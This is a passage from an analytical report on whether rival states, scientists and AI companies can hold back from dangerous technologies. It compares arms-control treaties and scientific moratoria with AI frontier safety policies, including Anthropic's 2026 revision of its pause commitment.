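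Experiments are also good at showing the effect of a rule change, provided that participants are randomly assigned to the rules they play under. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest testing monitoring, liability and coordinated slowdowns in this way. Results from volunteers wouldn't settle how the US or Chinese government would respond, but if a measure failed even among people with £2 at stake, its supporters would need a good explanation of why it should work between governments.

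## Treaties between rival states

Since 1945, rival states have negotiated limits on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, on missiles, and on the gases that destroy the ozone layer. Four questions apply to each attempt: what the states would give up, what a state could gain by cheating, how the others would find out, and what happened.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, trace the offer to a report that experts led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer wrote for the State Department. The experts believed inspections alone wouldn't be enough, so they proposed that a United Nations authority own the world's uranium and run every activity that could lead to a bomb. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that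 no state would be far ahead if the system broke down.

Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan, made its terms harsher for the Soviet Union. He demanded that no state be able to veto punishment, and he wanted Soviet resources surveyed first. The Americans would hand over their bombs only at the end. If the process collapsed after the survey, they would know far more about the Soviet program and would still have their bombs. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed reversing the order. States would destroy all atomic weapons within three months and would punish violators under their own laws.

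A country that cheated on the Baruch Plan without being caught might have ended up as the only one with the bomb. Detecting Soviet cheating would have required foreign inspectors across the Soviet Union, which Stalin opposed. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any scheme that would have given the Americans enough information without seeming to the Soviets to threaten their survival, since a map of atomic sites could also be used to bomb them. The fear had some basis. In 1949 the American military analyst George Eliot called for an ultimatum to Moscow to accept the plan or have its atomic facilities bombed.

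The UN's Atomic Energy Commission adopted the Baruch Plan by ten votes to none on December 30, 1946 (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviets tested their first bomb in August 1949, about four years earlier than American intelligence had thought most likely. The number of nuclear weapons rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

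Zaidi and Dafoe argue that the Baruch Plan's failure had more than enough causes. Stalin was already committed to building a bomb. Soviet papers in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that he followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable. Many American officials expected to keep their monopoly for years and to win any race that followed. Baruch spent much of his effort on the veto, although critics pointed out that it hardly mattered, because other states could go to war with a violator whatever the UN decided.

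Better diplomacy therefore probably would not have saved the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe think it would have needed very different circumstances to succeed, such as equal military power on both sides, fewer conflicts over Europe and Asia, or leaders who feared an arms race far more.

### Test bans and the spread of the bomb

In the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain gave up nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. Such tests had spread radioactive fallout around the world. The three countries had also discussed banning underground tests, but these were hard to tell from earthquakes without visiting the site. The United States wanted at least seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered no more than three, so underground tests stayed legal.

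The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty barred the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere but let them test underground. They had little reason to cheat, because they could learn most of what they needed from underground tests, and other countries could detect fallout from thousands of miles away. None of the three tested in the open air again. The treaty removed most of the fallout, although France and China did not join and continued testing in the air until 1974 and 1980. It did not slow the arms race, and the Americans and the Soviets each carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

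The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 required more of its members. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. In return, they got help with civilian nuclear power, and the nuclear states promised to negotiate disarmament but set no deadline. A country that cheated could gain a weapon that would deter much stronger enemies. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checked that nuclear material stayed in civilian use, but they mostly saw what governments chose to declare. An article in the magazine Asterisk compares the early treaty to a white picket fence. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. Iraq joined but ran a secret weapons program that inspectors uncovered only in the 1990s.

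Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 might have them by the 1970s. After India's first test in 1974, the CIA estimated that ten more countries had the means and the motive to build them. Only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea built bombs after that, and South Africa dismantled its six.

Asterisk attributes this mainly to governments that could have built a bomb and decided not to. The superpowers influenced those decisions by protecting allies that stayed non-nuclear, restricting exports of sensitive equipment, and threatening sanctions or force. Most of the export rules came after India's test, so a weak treaty became stronger as the danger became clearer. Secrecy was less useful. BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* excerpts the nuclear experts Rosenthal and Stern,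 who call it a "waning" asset because technology spreads as countries industrialize.

Nobody knows how many countries would have stayed non-nuclear without the treaty, since the forecasts may have been too gloomy. The nuclear powers were also much better at restraining others than themselves. When the Cold War ended, the United States and the Soviet Union had 57,000 nuclear weapons aimed at each other.

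### Limits on missiles and missile defense

The United States and the Soviet Union limited some of their weapons once each could destroy the other. They first discussed a freeze on long-range missiles in 1964. At the time, the rockets that carried warheads looked much like those that launched satellites, so the Americans wanted to inspect both missile sites and space launch sites, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s, the Soviets kept their military missiles in underground silos, which American satellites could recognize. The Americans then stopped asking for inspections.

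The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union produced a freeze on missile launchers in 1972. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of the same year, both sides also gave up defending their whole territory against missiles, because a working defense would have pushed the other side to build more missiles to get past it. Each side used its own means, such as satellites, to check on the other, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study by the Washington think tank CNAS of why such agreements succeed or fail.

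A state that cheated could hope for a military edge, but silos and giant radars took years to build, so the other side had time to respond. In 1983 American satellites spotted a radar in Siberia that broke the ABM Treaty. The Soviets admitted the breach in 1989 and later dismantled the radar. A bigger problem was that the launcher freeze didn't limit warheads. Both sides legally fitted several to each missile, so their arsenals kept growing.

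Later treaties went further. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, and inspectors confirmed that the two sides had destroyed nearly 2,700 of them. New START, signed in 2010, capped each side at 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and allowed 18 inspections a year.

None of these treaties is still in force. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 because it wanted defenses against smaller powers such as North Korea. It left the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. American officials also complained that China, which had never signed, could build as many such missiles as it liked. Russia suspended its part in New START in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Cheating was the main complaint only in the case of the INF Treaty.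 The ABM Treaty ended because it no longer suited the United States, and New START ended because relations had collapsed.

In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre count the ABM and INF treaties as successes for the roughly thirty years each lasted. An agreement to pace AI development might need to last only until safety work caught up, so it could succeed even if it were temporary.

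### Germs and poison gas

States that joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 promised not to develop, make or keep germ weapons. The convention provided no inspectors. A state that suspected another of breaking the ban could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (Trager 2022) explains that some powerful countries thought these weapons less effective than others they had, so checking compliance seemed less essential. President Nixon had already ended the American program in 1969 without waiting for other states to do the same.

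The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then built the largest germ-weapons program in history. It hid much of the work inside a civilian organization, Biopreparat, and employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. Western governments learned the scale of the program from a scientist who defected in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

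The Soviets gained biological weapons that their main rival had given up, with little risk of getting caught. Trager still thinks the ban has value, because almost no government now claims to have these weapons and scientists can't admit to working on them. But a ban that keeps most people out of a field is less useful when a single secret program could cause a disaster.

Poison gas is more useful in battle, if only because it forces the enemy to fight in masks. According to Trager, this is why states included monitoring in the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. Its inspectors visit both commercial and military plants, and members restrict trade in the most sensitive chemicals with countries outside the treaty. By 2023 the members had destroyed all of the roughly 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons they had declared.

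A member of the Chemical Weapons Convention could still secretly keep a small stock for terror or assassination. Syria joined in 2013 and went on using chemical weapons in its civil war. In 2018 Britain accused Russia of poisoning a former spy with a nerve agent, which Russia denies. Any member can demand a surprise inspection of another, but none ever has. Inspectors have therefore been much better at confirming the destruction of declared weapons than at finding hidden ones.

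### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. The original plan was to halve their use, but later amendments required a full phase-out. Nearly every country has joined, and production of the main ozone-destroying gases has fallen by about 99 percent.

Countries had unusually good reasons to comply with the Montreal Protocol. Substitutes for CFCs were affordable, and DuPont, the largest CFC producer, could expect to sell them. Richer countries paid poorer ones to switch. The United States, the largest user of CFCs, did not face a prisoner's dilemma, because its officials estimated that the cuts would prevent enough skin cancers to be worth the cost even if it acted alone.

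To discourage countries from staying out, members agreed not to trade in the gases with any that did. Suppose staying out saves a country $100 million but costs it $5 million in lost trade for every country that has joined. The country gains by staying out if there are ten members, but does better to join if there are thirty. Trade measures can therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

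Cheating on the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out ozone-depleting gases, gained violators only a cheaper product, and scientists could detect it by measuring the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down and emissions fell.

| Agreement | Limit | Gain from cheating | Checks | Outcome |
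|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | All atomic weapons | Possible monopoly on the bomb | International ownership and inspections | Never took effect |
| Partial Test Ban, 1963 | Tests above ground | Small | Fallout detection | The three original parties complied; testing moved underground |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Spread of the bomb | A powerful deterrent | Inspections, mainly of declared sites | Nine nuclear states; several cheats |
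| SALT and ABM, 1972 | Launchers and missile defenses | An edge, after years of building | Satellites | Arsenals grew; US left ABM in 2002 |
| INF, 1987 | Medium-range missiles | An edge in Europe or Asia | Satellites and inspections | Nearly 2,700 missiles destroyed; US left in 2019 |
| New START, 2010 | Long-range warheads | Small, given existing arsenals | Satellites and inspections | Russia suspended it in 2023; expired in 2026 |
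| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | All germ weapons | A weapon rivals had given up | None | Huge secret Soviet program |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | All chemical weapons | A tool of terror or assassination | Inspections, including of industry | Declared stocks destroyed; some use since |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Ozone-destroying gases | Cheaper products | National reports and air measurements | Near-complete phase-out |

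### What makes agreement likelier

Lamberth and Scharre argue that arms control succeeds when it is both desirable and feasible. States judge its desirability by weighing a weapon's military value against how cruel, indiscriminate or destabilizing it seems. Arms control is more feasible when the rule is clear, states can obey it and check on each other, and few states have to agree.

Whether an agreement is legally binding matters little. States have broken binding treaties and kept informal bargains, and they usually show restraint because they fear a rival will respond in kind. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, in which violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other. Germany used poison gas extensively in the Second World War, but never against an enemy that could retaliate with it.

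Simple rules help because everyone can see when someone has broken them. In the Second World War, the main European powers kept to "no gas" among themselves, but not to "no bombing of cities". Britain and Germany at first bombed only military targets. In August 1940, German bombers hit central London by mistake, Britain bombed Berlin in return, and both sides abandoned the limit. A limit on AI capability could also be broken by accident, because developers often don't know what a model can do until they have trained it.

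Rules can also fail to cover the way a technology develops. Before the First World War, states had banned gas released from projectiles, so Germany released it from canisters instead. A cap on training compute could fail similarly if better algorithms let developers train equally capable models with less compute.

The failures only partly fit these conditions. The Baruch Plan needed the agreement of very few states, but it met almost none of the other conditions. The germ-weapons ban met nearly every condition except verification. It was a simple, complete ban on a weapon that some major powers thought they could do without, yet it suffered the largest known breach. This suggests that the lack of one condition may cancel the benefit of the rest. The missile treaties had good verification and only two main parties, which helped them work but couldn't preserve them once one side wanted to leave.

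Desirability is also hard to judge in advance. If states give up a weapon, analysts can conclude that those states never valued it much, which makes the theory difficult to refute. To predict whether states will accept a limit on AI, analysts would have to measure how much the states value the restricted capability before the states decide.

### The treaties that get remembered

The historical record of treaties between rival states is a biased sample. CNAS finds that many successful agreements cover weapons that weren't particularly effective. States have also agreed not to build military bases on the moon, though few of them could have done so.

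Studying only successful treaties can mislead. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that states consider limits on 100 weapons, of which 20 are nearly useless and 80 are valuable. They reach lasting agreements on 15 of the useless weapons and 4 of the valuable ones. Someone who studies those 19 agreements may learn a lot about how to write a treaty, but states agreed to limit only 5 percent of the valuable weapons. Governments that see AI as the key to economic and military power will treat it like one of the valuable weapons.

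Trager similarly argues that "arms control does not happen when it limits the power of the powerful". The missile treaties are an exception, since the world's two most powerful states gave up weapons they wanted, but their forces were roughly equal and each gave up much the same thing. Selection can also hide successes, because restraint without a treaty attracts little attention. CNAS cites neutron bombs, which the United States and the Soviet Union held back from pursuing even though they had no formal agreement.

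### How far AI resembles the bomb

Most people who look for precedents for AI treaties turn to nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that make this comparison. According to these works, both technologies came out of scientific breakthroughs, have civilian and military uses, and could cause harm on a global scale. The works also list many differences, and most of those that discuss an "IAEA for AI" stress the limits of that model.

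Hatz argues that comparing AI with nuclear history is useful even where the comparison fails. It supplies concepts such as deterrence, helps people avoid plans that have failed before, and makes bold proposals easier to discuss. But she included only works that drew on nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, which leaves out most people who think the comparison is pointless. Her review is therefore better evidence of what supporters gain from the comparison than of whether they are right to use it.

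The strongest similarity between nuclear weapons and frontier AI is a physical bottleneck. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and a frontier model needs large numbers of advanced chips. Asterisk points out that the data centers used to train such models can be located and observed. But some of the researchers Hatz reviews note that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive. A country that steals a trained model can also copy it, which it can't do with a stolen bomb.

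Commercial value is a more serious difference. In the 1940s atomic energy had almost no customers. The Non-Proliferation Treaty could later offer countries nuclear power without the bomb, though the two were never fully separated. With AI, the model that earns the money may also be the one people fear. CFC makers could switch to another product that did the same job, but a developer under a capability limit would have no substitute for the more powerful model.

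Zaidi and Dafoe also note that private companies lead AI development, while governments controlled early nuclear technology. This is probably a smaller obstacle than it sounds, because a treaty can require governments to impose its rules on their own companies, as the chemical weapons and ozone treaties do. The harder problem is whether a government would want to impose such rules on companies it regards as national champions.

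The strategic value of nuclear weapons also levels off, which may not be true of AI. Once a country can retaliate even after a surprise attack, more bombs add little to its security, so it can safely accept a limit. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which better AI would stop being useful. If they are right, the side that is behind has little reason to accept a freeze. For China, a freeze would preserve the American advantage in computing power. Boudreaux, one of the researchers in Hatz's review, argues that the Soviets rejected the Baruch Plan for a similar reason. A common ceiling on capability would avoid this problem by letting China catch up, but the United States would lose its lead. The missile treaties were easier to reach because neither side was far ahead.

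Some of the differences favor an agreement on AI. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the great powers of 1946 knew less about each other than today's do and had more directly opposed interests. They wrote this in 2021, however, and relations between Washington and Beijing could make the comparison more or less favorable.

AI has also caused no public disaster on the scale of Hiroshima, though the attack on Hugging Face alarmed the industry. Supporters of a treaty sometimes assume that such a disaster would bring governments together, and there is some evidence for this. The test ban came less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, and the ozone treaty came two years after scientists reported a hole over Antarctica.

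A disaster does not always lead rival states to cooperate. Ten months after the bombing of Hiroshima, Baruch told the UN that it must choose "World Peace or World Destruction", according to Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), but his plan failed. Stalin had responded to the bombing by speeding up his own bomb project. The Cuban missile crisis made both superpowers fear the same danger, whereas Hiroshima showed Stalin what his rival could do. An AI disaster could have either effect. Governments might cooperate if it looked like an accident that could happen to any of them, but if it looked like a successful weapon, they might want the same weapon.

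## Restraint by scientists and industries

Seven years before Baruch presented his plan, a few physicists tried to keep the science behind the bomb from Nazi Germany. With no treaty or government behind them, they could only hope their colleagues would agree not to publish. Biologists have since tried to restrain their own work on DNA, cloning and artificial life, mostly with more success, partly because they had less to lose by holding back.

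### Fission research in 1939 and 1940

In early 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, realized that splitting a uranium atom might release enough neutrons to split others, in a chain reaction that could power a bomb. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes the plan that Szilard and his friends proposed that spring. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, to prove who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would share the results privately.

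Nearly everyone whose support Szilard needed agreed to secrecy. Enrico Fermi first responded "Nuts!" but gave way to the majority. Niels Bohr joined despite his doubts, and leading British physicists and a competing team in Washington also joined. But Frédéric Joliot, whose team in Paris was doing the same experiments as Szilard and Fermi, refused.

Joliot refused to join the pact not to publish because he believed in open science and thought a bomb was many years away. He also doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented agreement, which as far as he knew came from two refugees on the fringes of American physics. If others published first, his team might lose the credit and its funding for research on nuclear power. A news agency had also wrongly reported that Americans had published the key result. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American account,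 instead attributes his refusal to a letter that reached a journal before all the Americans had joined the pact. On either account, Joliot thought someone had already published.

On April 22, 1939, his team published an estimate that each fission releases three to four neutrons. The estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible, and scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, which began research programs. The Americans had also given up on secrecy by then.

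Secrecy worked a year later, when Fermi's team found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor, and a senior colleague persuaded Fermi not to publish. German scientists wrongly concluded that carbon was unsuitable and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. In June 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit began asking journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of scientists before publication. Within weeks the committee controlled everything Americans published on the subject, without government involvement.

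By then Germany was conquering France, and American physicists could see that secrecy would help their own side. They continued the research, which led to the bomb. The 1940 censorship therefore helped one side win a race. The 1939 attempt is a better test of whether rivals can restrain themselves, and it collapsed within weeks because one team refused.

### The Asilomar moratorium

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared that modified microbes could escape and cause cancer. Leading researchers stopped the riskiest experiments, and in 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences called for a worldwide moratorium on them. In February 1975 about 140 people, including lawyers, journalists and five Soviet scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that the work could resume under safety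 rules.

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) quotes Paul Berg, one of the organizers, as saying that academic and industrial laboratories "universally observed" the moratorium. Any well-equipped laboratory could have broken it to get ahead on important discoveries. But the pause lasted less than a year, the field was small, and an escaped microbe would probably have infected the researchers' own staff first. There was also little money in the technique yet. Herbert Boyer, one of its inventors, did not co-found the biotechnology company Genentech until 1976, a year after the conference.

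Berg could vouch only for the laboratories he knew about. In the same years, the Soviet Union was building a secret biological weapons program, which later used genetic engineering. Vermeer classifies genetic engineering as a technology without military uses, but only because he treats biological weapons separately. Asilomar is good evidence that civilian scientists can restrain each other, but not that they can restrain a military rival.

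### Cloned and edited babies

When Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, human cloning began to look possible. Governments broadly agreed that nobody should clone a baby, but they disagreed about cloning embryos for research, and in 2005 the United Nations settled for a nonbinding declaration. Vermeer calls this a failure of international governance.

Nobody has shown that they have cloned a person. Many countries ban it, and most people find the idea repellent. A clinic that tried would gain notoriety but few customers, and each attempt would very likely fail, since Dolly the sheep was the only success in 277 attempts. Countries that forbid cloning also lose nothing to countries that allow it.

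Scientists were less successful in preventing heritable gene editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in ways that its descendants inherit. By 2013 a tool called CRISPR-Cas9 had made such changes much easier, and in 2015 scientists called for a moratorium. Three years later, in November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies, whose DNA he had altered to make them resistant to HIV.

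He Jiankui could expect fame if the world accepted his work, and he needed only a small team and some willing couples. Other researchers knew about the project and didn't stop it. But he had broken Chinese regulations, and a court sentenced him to three years in prison. Scientists again called for a global moratorium, but this time leading researchers disagreed about whether one would help. Expert reports in 2020 and 2021 set out conditions and oversight for future use instead of recommending a strict ban.

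One scientist broke the moratorium on editing babies, but his breach didn't start a race. He was imprisoned, so other scientists had no reason to fear falling behind him, and no country became weaker because the first edited babies were born in China. If an AI developer broke a joint pause, its rivals would have much more to fear.

### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Life uses almost entirely one form of each, and mirror life would use the other. Immune systems, antibiotics and the viruses that kill bacteria mostly depend on the shape of molecules, so mirror bacteria might spread with little to stop them.

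In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against creating mirror organisms. Several of them had once considered it a long-term goal, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. The lead author, Kate Adamala, had been one of four scientists leading a US-funded project on mirror cells.

So far, restraint appears to have held. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, reported in July that no group was known to be trying to make a mirror organism, although the European Union, the United States and China had all funded such projects, some as recently as 2019. But there is still no binding ban. A UNESCO committee has recommended a global moratorium, while Britain's research funding agency has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people could misuse, as The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* explains. Gizmodo's *Scientists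 Gather to Confront the Doomsday Risks of Mirror Life* reports that some scientists want to abandon the goal of creating mirror life, while others think research could continue safely under restrictions.

This restraint is largely untested, because nobody can build a mirror organism yet. In *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, Glickstein (2026) expects that to take another 10 to 30 years. Chemists still make individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as longer-lasting drugs, and biologists are trying to build ordinary cells from scratch. The UN's scientific advisers warn that progress could make mirror life cheaper to create and enable more people to create it.

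Scientists can choose not to create mirror organisms that reproduce and still keep most of what is valuable in mirror biology. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observes that mirror bacteria, unlike nuclear weapons, seem to offer no substantial benefits. The valuable and dangerous parts of AI are harder to separate.

### When customers wanted the product

In the 1970s the US National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, feared that academic research on encryption would help other countries protect their messages. It tried to cut off funding for the research and failed. It then warned the organizers of a conference that their meeting would violate arms-export rules. The warning led to hearings in Congress. In 1979 the agency turned to talks with the universities, which agreed to a limited security review.

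That agreement weakened as banks, hospitals and online shops came to need encryption. American companies could generally export only weak versions, so they lost sales to foreign competitors. A National Academies report in 1996 found that the benefits of wider use outweighed the drawbacks, and within a few years the government had lifted most of the controls. Vermeer thinks the controls probably slowed the spread of strong encryption, but the users who worried the NSA most could still get it. Some of the weak versions remained in use, and researchers were still finding security holes linked to them in 2023.

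In 2010, Boeing's rival Airbus launched a more fuel-efficient version of its A320. Boeing responded with the 737 Max, which put larger engines on its old 737, instead of designing a new aircraft. The engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Boeing left the software out of the pilots' manuals, which helped it assure airlines that their pilots wouldn't need expensive simulator training. Two 737 Max crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

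Homeland Security News Wire concludes from such cases that scientific rivals may restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do. One Boeing aircraft can't establish that, and the company acted against its own interest, since grounding the fleet cost it about $20 billion. Boeing seems to have underestimated the danger while trying to catch up. AI developers could make the same mistake even if a disaster would badly hurt them. Regulators around the world eventually grounded Boeing's aircraft.

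### Technologies that nobody pursued

In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues that valuable technologies can be held back, and he lists dozens that people delayed or abandoned. The United States gave up on nuclear-powered aircraft and on radioactive dust as a weapon. The physicist Edward Teller proposed a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it never got beyond the planning stage. Soviet officials canceled an early version of the internet. Between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programs were started or considered, and most of them ended without a bomb.

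Maas thinks such cases are more common than people realize, because people remember the weapons states build better than the plans they cancel. People may also assume that an abandoned technology would never have worked. Maas may be right, but his list, like the record of successful treaties, can't show how often restraint succeeds. Also, many of the projects ended because of cost, bureaucratic infighting or better alternatives, and only a few because of concern about the danger.

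In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) lists technologies that seem valuable but that people slowed down for safety or ethical reasons, including nuclear power, genetically modified food, human cloning and gene editing. American regulators banned human trials of a vaccine against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium kills about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Grace concludes that economic pressure is weaker than people assume and that slowing AI would be fairly ordinary.

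She adds that restraint doesn't always require a treaty. People may avoid a technology because it is stigmatized, or because they see that it would harm them. If an AI system would probably kill its makers, they have no reason to build it. That argument works only on developers who believe the danger is that high.

### The cost of holding back alone

The main objection to these precedents is that most of the technologies offered little money or military advantage. Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* names five conditions that made restraint on mirror life possible. Scientists agreed that the harm could not be contained, the field was small, its pioneers were willing to give up their own work, no commercial money had gone into the dangerous part, and no country had staked its competitive position on being first. The article argues that AI meets none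 of these conditions.

That is too strong for late 2026. Only a handful of companies work at the frontier, and some of their leaders have called for a slower pace. But the last two conditions are missing, and they matter most because they determine what a developer loses if it holds back and its rivals don't.

| Case | What a party could lose by holding back alone | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing fission research, 1939 | Scientific credit and research funding | Restraint failed within weeks |
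| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | A few months' lead on discoveries | Held until safety rules replaced it |
| Human cloning | Very little | No confirmed case |
| Heritable gene editing | Very little, apart from fame | One known breach by 2018, then prison |
| Mirror life | Very little so far | Holding, but untested |
| Encryption exports | Sales to foreign competitors | Controls collapsed |
| Boeing 737 Max | Aircraft orders to Airbus | Two fatal crashes |

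Grace's more valuable examples don't fully answer this objection. A country that builds no nuclear reactors can generate electricity in other ways, and a country that delays a vaccine harms its own people but doesn't make itself vulnerable to a rival. The abandoned nuclear weapons programs are stronger evidence because a bomb has obvious military value. But protection and pressure from the superpowers influenced many of the decisions to abandon them, so those governments weren't relying on trust alone.

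Vermeer compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and the comparison suggests that the right precedent depends on how AI develops. If dangerous models require scarce hardware and governments agree on the risk, controls like those on nuclear material might work. If people can build such models cheaply, controls could fail as they did for encryption, and governments would have to rely more on shared norms among researchers. The same capability could move from the first case to the second as it becomes cheaper to build.

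AI most resembles encryption, the 737 Max and fission research in 1939 in the strength of the incentive to proceed. Restraint failed in all three cases, though the physicists nearly achieved it. Weart thinks Joliot's team might have taken the pact more seriously if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them about it. Fermi did write to Joliot in February 1939, two days after Szilard did, to say that he was also working on fission, but he did not mention secrecy.

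## What AI companies promised and kept to

AI companies have published their promises, mostly in documents called frontier safety policies, which set out when a model is too dangerous to train or release without stronger precautions. Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023), and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months. Each company writes its own policy and can change it, so a company facing competition may be tempted to drop any promise that would slow it down.

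### How a frontier safety policy works

A policy has three main parts. A capability threshold describes a dangerous ability, such as helping someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. A test checks whether a model has that ability. If it does, the company must put a safeguard in place before continuing.

Under the policy that Anthropic adopted in May 2025, this worked as follows:

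1. Staff checked whether a model was notably more capable than the last one they had fully tested. Four times as much effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms) or six months of accumulated improvements triggered full testing.
2. Testers tried to draw out dangerous abilities. They used versions without safety training, because attackers might steal a model or trick it into ignoring its rules.
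3. Anthropic had to show that the model was unlikely to reach the threshold. If it couldn't, it had to act as though the model had crossed it.
4. Crossing the threshold required a set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which protect against misuse and theft.
5. If those safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic could use quicker measures that protected equally well. Otherwise it would "restrict model deployment and further scaling".

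These rules put the burden of proof on the company but also let it judge whether it had met that burden. The chief executive and a senior employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, made the final decision and then shared it with the board.

Anthropic kept to these rules in May 2025. It wasn't sure that its newest models had crossed the threshold for biological weapons, but it applied the ASL-3 safeguards anyway. Anthropic (2026) called the cost reasonable, although it had expected the security standard alone to need 5 to 10 percent of its employees. The company was less consistent about smaller duties. It admitted in 2024 that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities.

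### Anthropic's promise to pause

The first version of the policy required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. This duty didn't depend on what rivals did. On February 24, 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced it with three promises that do:

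| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | Match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can |
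| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

None of these promises covers a close race in which a rival is careless, the situation at the center of the coordination problem. In the stag hunt at the start of this report, a developer needed to be only half sure that its rival would show restraint. Anthropic now asks for strong evidence about every competitor at the frontier, so one secretive rival could release it from its promise. The duties to delay also apply only to "highly capable" models, which Version 3.0 defined as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

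Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others didn't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful developer could no longer do useful safety research. PC Gamer reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave Time magazine a similar reason, citing competitors "blazing ahead". But Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise because it expected rivals to be careless.

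Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call version 3.0 the most significant update yet to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Holden Karnofsky, who pushed for the rewrite inside Anthropic, thinks people had misunderstood the old version. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving the impression that it had bound itself. One critic, commenting on Karnofsky's post on the forum LessWrong, called the move from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "massive".

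Karnofsky is right that Anthropic never gave up its power to change the policy. But a promise that a company can rewrite is useful only if others expect the company to keep it. Any rival that had counted on Anthropic to pause learned in February that Anthropic might not, and now has less reason to believe its next promise.

Since April, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has stated more clearly that the company may pause in other situations too. The July version (2026) adds that Anthropic "would strongly consider" doing so. This wording doesn't commit Anthropic to a pause, so a rival can't count on it to make one.

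### OpenAI's clause about rivals

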